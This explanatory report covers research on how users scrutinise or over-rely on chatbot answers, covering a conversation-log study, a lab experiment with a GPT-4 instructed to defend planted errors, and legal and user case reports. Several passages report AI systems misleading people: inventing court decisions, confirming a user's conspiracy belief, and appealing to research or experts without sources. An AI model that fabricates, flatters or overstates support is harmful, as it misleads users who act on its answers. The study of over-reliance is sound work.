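Users show little resistance in flagged conversations, but those conversations are a small and unusual group. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to answers in general, using two public collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared by link, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to have them collected. A language model classified the user's next message after each answer. If a chatbot says that applications close on Friday, "Where does it say that?" is checking, "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and moving on to the next question is accepting.

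Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. Whether this is too few depends on how often the answers were wrong, which nobody measured. If a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, a user with perfect judgment would accept 80 answers in 100, more than these users did. In the other 71 per cent of replies, some users may have looked the answer up elsewhere.

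Biswas and Lin could classify an answer only if the user replied to it. Their data therefore also omit the cases that matter most for advice-following, in which someone reads a recommendation, closes the chat and acts on it.

How often users scrutinised the AI's replies varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged the AI at least about 71 per cent of the time. These conversations were more common when people opened with a technical problem (14.0 per cent) or a search for information (12.4 per cent) than with a writing task (5.2 per cent). A program that crashes gives its user a more immediate reason to object than a badly judged personal letter does.

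Users checked and challenged more often after answers with a disclaimer, which in this study means any stated condition or limit. If 10 users check and 10 challenge for every 100 who accept an ordinary answer, the estimates imply that about 15 would check and 17 would challenge for every 100 who accept an answer with a disclaimer. The difference was much smaller for answers with words of uncertainty, with about 11 checking and 10 challenging. These are correlations, and the disclaimers may not be the cause. A model may add conditions when a question is hard or its answer is poor, and users would then have objected anyway. The study adjusted for subject, answer length and model, but not for answer quality.

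Many answers sounded better supported than they were. About 32 per cent used language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a written web address. A user who wants to check a claim about "recent studies" therefore often has to ask first which studies it refers to. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the word-matching software raised false alarms and the saved records may have lost links that users saw on screen. Even after a correction for false alarms, such language was about 16 times as common as web addresses.

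The records are also unrepresentative. Anthropic's outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat and found that it contained more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude. The 28.7 per cent figure may not hold for people asking about a pension or a diagnosis.

### Behavioural signs of over-reliance

A conversation record contains only what people typed, but how they scroll, copy and edit may also indicate over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* tested this with 77 participants from two universities. The researchers ran a controlled experiment rather than studying everyday use because they needed to know which answers were wrong.

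Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They worked with a version of GPT-4 whose instructions included planted errors (11 for the article and 20 for the trip) and told it to defend them if anyone objected. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, pause, copy and paste. For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final answer. For the rankings, it was how much worse the person did with the model than without it.

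Software then searched the recordings for sequences of 10 to 60 seconds that went with high or low scores. Five patterns emerged:

| | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copies or pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Starting the task (article and trip) | No distinct pattern | Reading the task closely at the start |
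| Consulting the model (ranking) | Returning to its answer for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking alone |
| Editing (article) | Skimming, then pasting long passages | Going to particular places and changing them |
| Hesitating (ranking) | A long pause and a rewritten question, then adopting the answer | No distinct pattern |

The last pattern suggests that doubt alone doesn't protect people. These participants apparently paused because they were unsure, asked the model, and accepted what it told them. The evidence is thin because it comes from a group of nine. One of the more careful participants asked the model about conditions on the moon and used the answers to make the ranking, drawing on the model's knowledge without handing over the decision.

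Some of the link between copying and over-reliance is mechanical, because anyone who pastes a whole text also pastes its errors. If the model had made no errors, copying would have saved time without making the result worse. The recordings show how much someone checks, but they indicate over-reliance only if we also know whether the answer was wrong. A chatbot that interrupted everyone who copied a paragraph would annoy many people who were using it sensibly.

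The researchers had also told participants to use the model and set time limits that were hard to meet without it. People planning a real trip can spend a week on it, and they pay for the hotel themselves.

### What individual cases can and cannot show

A single case can show how an AI's answer led to harm, which averages can't do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit that Biswas and Lin cite, lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented, and the judge sanctioned them in June 2023. The lawyers could have checked the decisions by looking each one up, and their profession already required them to, so a disclaimer telling them to verify the answer would have added no new duty.

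The customer in the Air Canada case had little reason to doubt the chatbot and trust another part of the same website instead. Not checking a chatbot's answer can therefore be quite reasonable for a traveller, even though it can be negligent for a lawyer.

In the Claude conversations, often nobody but the user could check what Claude said. When people sent a message that Claude had written to a former partner, only they could judge whether it sounded like them, and they often realised that it didn't after the other person had blocked or rejected them. When Claude had confirmed a conspiracy, the people best placed to object were sometimes relatives or colleagues whom the user now suspected. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation. These accounts are less reliable than a court record, because a language model merged about 50 conversations into each description, and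 Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that such summaries didn't always match the transcripts.

Case reports can't show how common a failure is, because uneventful use goes unreported. If newspapers report 20 disasters from 10 million consultations with one chatbot and 5 from 100,000 consultations with another, the second has fewer reported disasters but 25 times the rate, at 50 per million consultations compared with 2. Case collections almost never include the number of consultations. They also leave out people who avoided harm because they followed the chatbot's advice instead of their own judgment.

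Some failures are also more likely to come to light than others. When a court filing contains a false citation, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look it up. The official's report on the bus route may have no reader with a similar reason to check it. If a chatbot understated how many pensioners depend on the route, and the council cut it, those passengers would not know about the error.
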